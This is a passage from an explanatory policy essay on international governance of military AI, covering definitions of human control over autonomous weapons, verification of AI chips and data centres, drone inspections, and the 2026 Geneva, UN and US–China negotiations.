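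Armies would find the ban on targeting people the hardest part to accept, because their drones could not attack infantry once jamming cut the radio links. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex judgements the law requires. According to Anews, it also warns that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

### What counts as human control

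The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known phrase in the debate, but governments have not agreed what it requires. Even the ICRC has varied its wording. In 2021, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommended "sufficient human control and judgement". In March 2026 the ICRC asked for "effective human supervision", and that November its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control".

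The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful control. A commander could meet this standard by deciding to launch a weapon into an area where anything resembling its target is likely to be hostile. Meaningful control, read strictly, would require a person to approve each strike, which would rule out automatic defences against rockets.

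Vague wording makes agreement easier because governments can sign the same sentence and interpret it differently, but inspectors need something they can observe. Drafters could replace an adjective such as "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" with conditions, for example that the operator sees an image of the target, has at least 30 seconds to decide and handles no more than 20 targets an hour. Commanders would resist such numbers because they buy the software for its speed. Even with the full 30 seconds, an operator might approve whatever the software recommended, as research on automation bias suggests. The ICRC's limits on area, duration and type of target avoid part of this problem because they restrict what a weapon can do even when its operator is careless.

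A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is simpler to write, but it would have to say which steps it covers. If it covered only the final order, AI could still be used to warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response within minutes. Garcia is also concerned about early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence, where AI errors could shape a decision that a person formally makes. A stronger rule might require a second warning from a source that does not use AI before any leader considers launching. It would also have to cover systems for launching after an attack has killed the leaders. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, which would have let a few officers in a bunker order a launch once sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had failed. Nuclear-armed states would have to trust each other to comply with most of these rules.

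### Counting chips and finding data centres

The hardware behind the most advanced AI is easier to check. Most AI runs on chips called GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking them into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. If those companies and their governments cooperated, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. China's own chip industry would have to accept the same inspections.

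Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can also be traced, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 10 megawatts and gives off as much heat. It could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The estimates assume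 that nobody is hiding the site. If a government tried to hide one, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

A ban on training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations is much easier to police if the limit is high. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose an H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would then take about eight years to reach 10²⁷, but only 29 days to reach 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach 10²⁴ in 29 days. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs, so governments would have to lower the limit over time, making violations harder to detect.

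### Checking what a data centre does

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. The fullest study of this is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin School's AI governance initiative. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

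The main idea is to let inspectors check computing jobs without seeing the data. A trusted device would convert all the data entering and leaving a group of chips into a short code, called a fingerprint, that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them. The operator would hand over the fingerprints immediately, and the inspectors would later pick some jobs at random. The operator would then send the original data for those jobs to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there would confirm that the data match the fingerprints, test whether each job followed the rules, and report only the result. If one job in a thousand broke the rules, checking 3,000 random jobs would catch at least one violation 95 per cent of the time.

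Trustworthy fingerprints could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some leading chips that keeps data sealed while the chip processes it and certifies which program ran. The alternative is a separate device on the network cables. A rival would find this easier to trust because both sides could inspect it or build it together, whereas nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think states could design and install devices outside the chips within months, but putting new features into chips would take years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a device. The device would supply raw evidence of what passed through, and somebody would still have to check it against the rules.

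Until such devices exist, human inspectors can do some of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they need many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. For chips sold abroad, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections and live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera. These can show that chips are where the buyer said they were, but not what the chips compute.

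| Method | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres of about 10,000 advanced chips or more, unless well hidden | In use |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible if the few producers cooperate |
| Video inspection | Whether known chips are in the declared place | Fairly established |
| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared equipment and, with enough access, forbidden work | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
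| Confidential computing | Which program ran, without showing the data | On some leading chips; needs testing against expert attackers |
| Network devices and a neutral data centre | Whether randomly chosen jobs followed the rules | Design stage |
| Software fingerprints in weapons | Whether a weapon still carries the approved program | Speculative |

### Why weapons are harder to check

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They ask how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to get close when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals a great deal about other things. Coe and Vaynman described the same conflict between detection and secrecy, and here its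 severity depends on the technology.

The same plants can make nuclear fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside them. Governments accepted these inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would prove to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

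By the late 1970s, satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from harmless spacecraft, and inspecting satellites could expose secrets. President Jimmy Carter wanted to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978, but a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The Americans, in turn, suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration concluded in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems. Talks in the late 1980s also failed, even while the superpowers were agreeing to intrusive inspections of their missiles.

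Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They find that states have failed to limit almost all the technologies in it, including drones and cyber weapons, and they place AI there too. These technologies are also useful and mostly recent, which might be enough to explain why states would not give them up. But in the records of the anti-satellite talks, officials name the problems this combination creates, so Vaynman and Volpe's explanation fits at least that case well.

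Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about checking large data centres than Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would fail because its inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data. Human inspectors would need that access, but if a neutral machine could check the rules and report only yes or no, a state could prove its compliance without exposing its secrets, and data centres would leave the dead zone. Nobody knows whether such a system would withstand a determined intelligence service. Both groups expect rules on AI weapons to remain very difficult to check. Harack and colleagues rate such checks as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

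### An inspector visits a drone brigade

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every drone strike, and an inspector must confirm that a brigade with 2,000 attack drones complies. Each drone has a camera, a radio and a small computer, which it needs to navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signal. The same computer could run a program that chooses targets, and the drone would look the same with or without that program.

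The inspector could ask for proof that the AI cannot operate the weapon. On a drone that drops grenades, the release could respond only to the operator's radio. A drone that destroys itself on impact is harder to lock, because steering it into the target also fires it. Its makers would have to put the lock on the fuse, so that the warhead stayed inert until an approval signal arrived. The inspector could then fly a few drones at dummy targets without sending the signal. Harack and colleagues point out that a program at the ground station could send the signal instead of a person, though they add that the lock would still restrict the drone, because it would have to stay in contact with its base. Another problem is that examining the wiring would show the inspector how to defeat the drone.

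The brigade could instead show that the onboard computer is too weak to pick targets by itself. But mechanics could fit a better one after the inspector left, and as programs become more efficient, a weak computer will be able to do more.

The inspector could also check the software, perhaps by using a special component that reports the fingerprint of the drone's program and comparing it with that of an approved version. No such component is known to exist, and the army would worry that anyone who got hold of a drone could copy its program. Another suggestion is to bind one program permanently to each drone. That would prevent cheating by update, but also block the honest updates that an army at war constantly needs.

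Without such a component, the inspector has to take drones apart. If the brigade has altered 20 of the 2,000 and the inspector examines 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered drone is about 64 per cent. Even if all 100 are clean, a technician could load new software onto the whole fleet that night.

Logs could cover the time between visits. The drone is destroyed when it strikes, so the ground station would record every approval, with the time, the operator and the image on the screen. Each day the brigade would send cryptographic fingerprints of the logs to a neutral body, and it could hand over the logs themselves months later, perhaps after a war. If the brigade changed the logs in the meantime, they would no longer match the fingerprints. But it could still falsify them from the start by having a program press the approval button. Ninety approvals in two minutes would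 look suspicious, but the program could add random delays.

The inspector could report that the drones examined that day did not arm without a signal and that the logs matched their fingerprints. The inspector still could not be sure whether a person had considered each strike. The best evidence might come from a soldier who disclosed what had happened. An enemy could also find evidence in the wreckage, or see a drone keep choosing new targets after jamming had cut its radio link.

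### Measures that need little trust

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise states to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. One such rule would require uncrewed ships to keep their distance from other navies. The drawback is that states can respond only after a violation, when the damage may already be done.

Notifications also work without inspectors. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at least a day before they test a long-range missile, so that neither mistakes the test for an attack. Governments could do the same for exercises with large numbers of drones. A false notice would be risky because the other side could watch what happened and would trust the next notice less.

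An incident channel would let one government tell another that a drone had strayed because of a fault and that no attack was under way. Officers with authority to speak would have to staff it at all hours and be able to report a fault without accepting legal blame. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss crisis protocols for AI. Similar arrangements have a mixed record. Harack and colleagues note that governments have agreed to report health emergencies to the World Health Organization but have not done so consistently in major outbreaks. A government that suspects its own software has killed another country's sailors would have similar reasons to delay reporting it.

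Shared test methods could reduce the number of such incidents. Suppose two armies agree that a program for recognising vehicles must be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake, so 299 clean trials are fairly good evidence that it meets the standard, but only in the conditions tested. A program that passed in summer would need another 299 trials in snow, and more after any update that might change its behaviour. Each army could run the trials itself and keep the results secret.

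Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the content of tests secret too, even when everyone knows the method, so that developers cannot train their software to pass. Governments may find methods easier to share than equipment, because a published test procedure cannot contain a hidden way to disable a weapon. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, Pakistani officials feared that it might let Washington stop them from using those weapons.

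### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, have also proposed a way to get some military AI out of the dead zone. They argue that governments can choose to make military technology look different from civilian technology. In the early 1960s, the superpowers launched nuclear missiles and space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so satellites could tell them apart.

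Vaynman and Volpe describe an "AI cartel" of the leading AI states and companies. Members would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on separate chips and networks, and design it so that auditors could follow its reasoning. They would not have to limit how much of it they built. Rivals could see one another's forces more clearly, which would make secret build-ups harder and later limits possible. States outside the cartel would face stricter conditions and would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from members. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and large markets.

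The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members set common rules for nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008. Vaynman and Volpe think no single country could run such a system for AI, because too many others can develop the technology. They think even the United States and China together would not be enough.

A watermark would prove that a system is military, but a state could cheat by leaving it out, so auditors would still need access to systems that the state had declared civilian. The plan also conflicts with Hegseth's 30-day rule for putting commercial models into military use. Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that a cartel would work only if secret cheating could not bring a large or lasting advantage. That condition may hold for drones and targeting programs, but perhaps not for superintelligence.

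### Penalties and reasons to join

Some proposals would build the penalty into the chips, which would stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. A state that broke the rules would lose its licences. Several governments could share the power to issue them, but if all had to agree, each would have a veto. An enemy could also disable everyone's chips by destroying the site where one government kept its key. No great power would run its armed forces on hardware that a rival could switch off, so such licences are more plausible for civilian data centres.

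A familiar penalty for breaking the rules is refusing to sell chips or the machines that make them. Few companies produce either, so this could hurt most countries. Washington already restricts sales to China, so it has less left to threaten there and could do more by offering to lift the restrictions in return for inspections. If a country breaks limits on drones, the most likely penalty is that the other side stops observing them too.

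Weaker states would want something in return for accepting rules that others wrote. Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs a programme to help them use it. Harack and colleagues consider similar offers for AI, including chips, training, money and access to finished models. Suppliers would have to accept some risk that recipients would pass these on or put them to military use. Shared testing ranges might also appeal to countries that cannot afford their own.

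Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports starting with a light compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group. As he describes it in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the compact would contain shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a collective response. More governments could accept it than a treaty with inspectors, and it would suit dangers that every government fears. It would do less for a country like Finland, which left the landmine treaty because its neighbour Russia had never joined.

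## How far governance has got

After a decade of diplomacy on military AI, realists would expect the strongest states to have accepted only rules that require them to give up little. Garcia hopes that smaller countries, scientists and campaigners can build rules for everyone's benefit while the great powers compete, and that the great powers will eventually find it hard to stay outside them. Governments have tried to write such rules at a treaty forum in Geneva, at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a series of summits. The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly.

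### Geneva and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets out general principles and adds a protocol for each kind of weapon its members agree to restrict. It has 128 parties and five protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since.

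The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. If each of the 128 parties were 99 per cent likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice governments influence one another and most dislike objecting alone, but a single government willing to do so can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used the rule to block talks on a binding treaty. In one earlier round, Russia and the United States objected even to listing human control as a critical issue for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

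One advantage of the consensus rule is that any protocol adopted under it would have the consent of the countries that make the most advanced weapons, which the landmine treaty never had. But the CCW has not banned a weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, and its latest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing unexploded munitions.

Russia has also used the consensus rule to hold up procedure. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers, so the meeting went ahead informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next year's meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to approving the report, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

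The experts nevertheless agreed by consensus, on 4 September 2026, on a set of "elements" for an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, called this an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed text was weaker than the draft. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. In earlier sessions, China had joined them and Israel in insisting that the text cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, although most states wanted to delete the word, as SIPRI records. A rule limited to "lethal" weapons might not cover a drone built to wreck vehicles.

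### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, while the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted a result within one year. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

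On the first morning, Russia objected to the European Union and campaign groups taking part in the debate, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. No other state backed the objection. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Delegates then did most of the week's work informally behind closed doors.

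*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, marking wording not yet agreed. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law. The treaty's supporters then made several concessions, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding "elements".

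At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the corridors, delegates said that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone, and the text called on states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference ended shortly before five.

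Russia clearly blocked the word. How much blame the United States shares is less clear. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, writes that both countries gradually weakened the text and got what they had sought, a process in which either can veto binding rules. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a consensus, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Another diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia, as HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports. The two accounts can both be true, because Washington opposed a binding treaty but could still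 be constructive about the wording when Russia was certain to object.

The countries that make AI weapons also don't fall neatly into two camps. The Guardian's report lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. But an American report relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. France's proposal for a mixture may explain why reporters placed it on both sides.

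### What the new mandate allows

According to A News, the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group must agree on the text by consensus, and the CCW's parties must then adopt it by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it at either stage.

In 2021 the group's task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 it was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), wording that Reaching Critical Will said at the time gave an "illusion" of approaching negotiations. The verb has since changed back to "elaborate", but the task now covers a whole instrument rather than possible measures. This is progress, but it took five years, during which Ukraine went from buying drones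 to making millions of them.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She conceded that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline he and the president of the Red Cross committee had set in 2023. The committee regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine.

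Because the talks required consensus, Meyer and his allies could either accept a weak text or go home without one. He told reporters that leaving "with empty hands" would be terrible for the United Nations. A government willing to see talks fail has a strong position against governments that are not. The same imbalance would exist in any forum that gives a veto to a country with little interest in the result.

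### Votes in New York

Each of the UN General Assembly's 193 members has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind them. Members vote on disarmament texts twice, first in the First Committee, which all countries sit on, and then in the full Assembly. Some delegations miss one of the votes, so the totals differ.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
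|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completing the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 | Committee vote only |

The 2023 totals come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the First Committee's total also appears in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch gives both votes for 2024. For 2025, the committee's vote comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025) and the Assembly's from the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 163 votes of 29 October 2026 were cast in the First Committee, as the International Committee of the Red Cross's statement shows, although news agencies reported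 them as a decision of the General Assembly. The full Assembly normally takes up the committee's texts in December.

Support for the resolutions has barely changed, with 164 committee votes for the first and 163 for the latest, but their demands have grown. In 2023 members asked the secretary-general to collect opinions, and in 2026 they asked for negotiations. In May 2025, officials from 96 countries met in New York for the Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

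The great powers did not move with the majority. The United States was not among the four countries that opposed or the eleven that abstained in December 2023, but in October 2026 it voted against, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained both times. It supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The Guardian reported that China also signalled in Geneva that it was open to a new protocol. China risks little by doing so while Russia is sure to refuse one.

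A vote for a resolution also commits a government to less than it seems. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states had said by September 2026 that they wanted to move to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members. Even if the CCW decided by vote, the treaty's supporters would then have had a majority but not the two-thirds that UN conferences often require.

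The Assembly has also taken up military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to United Nations records. A Mexican resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command had less support. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia, all nuclear-armed, were among the opponents. Their votes don't necessarily mean they want machines in charge of their missiles, since nuclear-armed states often vote against any text that tells them how to run their arsenals. But the resolution drew fewer votes than those on autonomous weapons, even though keeping nuclear decisions in human hands ought to be the easiest rule to accept.

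### Summits and declarations

The organizers of the REAIM summits tried to avoid these disputes by asking states for less. The Netherlands hosted the first summit with South Korea in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call for responsible use. The United States also launched its Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy there. States that join promise, among other things, to test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states joined, but China and Russia did not. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed its document but China did not.

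Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third summit on military AI, held in Spain in February 2026. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the Biden administration led the early global dialogue and the Trump administration has since "torpedoed" it. The declaration was non-binding and contained no inspections or limits on numbers, so fear of cheating cannot explain the refusals. Military disadvantage cannot explain them either, since a country can sign and change nothing.

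One explanation is that both governments object to others setting the terms, even mild ones. That would fit Hegseth's dislike of outside limits on "any lawful use" and China's preference for processes it helps to run. Another is that by 2026 neither wanted to sign without the other. Either way, voluntary principles are no longer the easy first step their supporters expected.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

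The United States and China, which both refused to sign in Spain, held three summits with each other in 2026. Their agreements on AI began earlier, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the final decision, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so what the two presidents said is not in dispute.

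After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Specialists who discussed the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet has one sentence on the channel, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's one-page statement adds that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). During the visit, Trump made clear that the United States would not slow down AI, according to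 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The most ambitious understanding, between Trump and Xi, is also the least documented. The two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over disputed text. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The official Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, which appeared when the American readout had not yet been published. In Geneva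 that week, American delegates said only that the presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

| Meeting | Published by a government | Only reported | Checks announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Biden and Xi | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | None |
| September 2026, Trump and Xi | Agreement to set up an AI incident channel; military crisis memorandum to be signed | | None |
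| November 2026, Trump and Xi | More cooperation on AI (Chinese readout) | No "major" military operation without a human involved (Bessent) | None |

Bessent's version would not restrict most military AI. A president who orders a campaign is "involved" in it, even if software then picks every target. A single drone strike or a warship's automatic defence is presumably not a major operation, though either might start a war. Writing the understanding down would require the two governments to define "major" and "involved", which may be partly why they left it unwritten.

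Even so, it goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The meeting still went ahead, so rivals can evidently talk about accidents while competing over chips.

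It is unclear how long such understandings will last. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them remained in power, an assurance that does not cover their successors. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as more durable because they give working officials and the two militaries regular dealings with each other. Russian President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting, but the reported understanding on military AI includes only the United States and China.

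### British and Chinese proposals

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these four headings is specifically about armed forces, but the compact would include disclosure and independent checks, which the US–China agreements lack.

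The G20 has an advantage over REAIM because the United States, China, Russia and India are all members and already attend. But it decides by consensus, so the compact will face the same difficulty that defeated the treaty's supporters in Geneva. Britain's position is also awkward because, according to The Guardian, its diplomats were among those who preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons nine days before Burnham's appeal.

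China has been building its own following. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These efforts reach governments that, as Chesterman observed, have no place in most Western-led schemes. They offer help with the technology but do little to limit how the Chinese army uses it. Countries that depend on Chinese AI may also be slower to criticise Chinese weapons, and American partners face the same temptation with American weapons.

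### A ceiling, or rules that come from below

On one reading of this record, narrow deals are the most anyone can expect from rivals. Washington and Beijing have been willing to talk about nuclear launch and accidents, which both fear, but not to sign even voluntary principles that other countries wrote. Glaser's idea of cooperation as self-help predicts this quite well. The pattern also matches CENJOWS's view that informal ways of reducing risk are replacing treaties.

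The weakness of this reading is that the narrow deals have little substance. An agreement to set up a channel does not help an admiral whose drone has strayed until the channel exists, and an understanding known mainly from a television interview gives a general nothing to comply with. The deals also cover only two countries, so Russia, Israel, Turkey and Iran, which have their own drones or autonomous weapons, are not bound by what Trump and Xi agreed. A war between two of them could still draw in a great power.

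The other reading is that middle powers can lead. Austria brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, the Netherlands chaired the expert talks in Geneva, and Brazil spoke for 47 states in September 2026. If the CCW talks remain stuck, these countries can write a treaty elsewhere and let others join later, as other states did with landmines and, in 2008, with cluster munitions. Løvold thinks serious governments must now do this. The General Assembly could start the process by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

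Such a treaty might constrain the great powers without their consent. An ally that had joined could refuse to host forbidden weapons or to fight beside them, and planners who need allies would have to take that into account. Some middle powers also have companies that the great powers cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch firm ASML and South Korea's memory makers. So far, though, the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales largely at Washington's urging, and cheap attack drones do not need the most advanced chips.

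Past treaties of this kind only partly changed the behaviour of the strongest states. The United States has not joined the ban on cluster munitions and sent them to Ukraine in 2023. The UN votes in New York also suggest that majorities have limited influence on great powers, because the United States moved from support to opposition while the majority held steady. If the 160 votes had made it feel isolated, it would have been expected to move in the other direction.

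The middle powers are also divided. South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit and hosted the second, but The Guardian's report lists it with Japan, Turkey and Britain among the states that resisted a binding law. Restraint by these countries' arms industries would matter, and several have a dangerous neighbour. A treaty without them would mostly bind states that were not going to build autonomous weapons anyway. It could still help define the weapons and set standards for human control, and later negotiators could use both.

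So far, the first reading better predicts what the great powers will sign. The second is untested, because no coalition has yet opened negotiations on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The two approaches can largely proceed together, since a Brazilian diplomat can draft a treaty while an American officer sets up a hotline. The experts' two years end in 2028, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an understanding that rests on his friendship with Xi may have to be in writing by then to survive.
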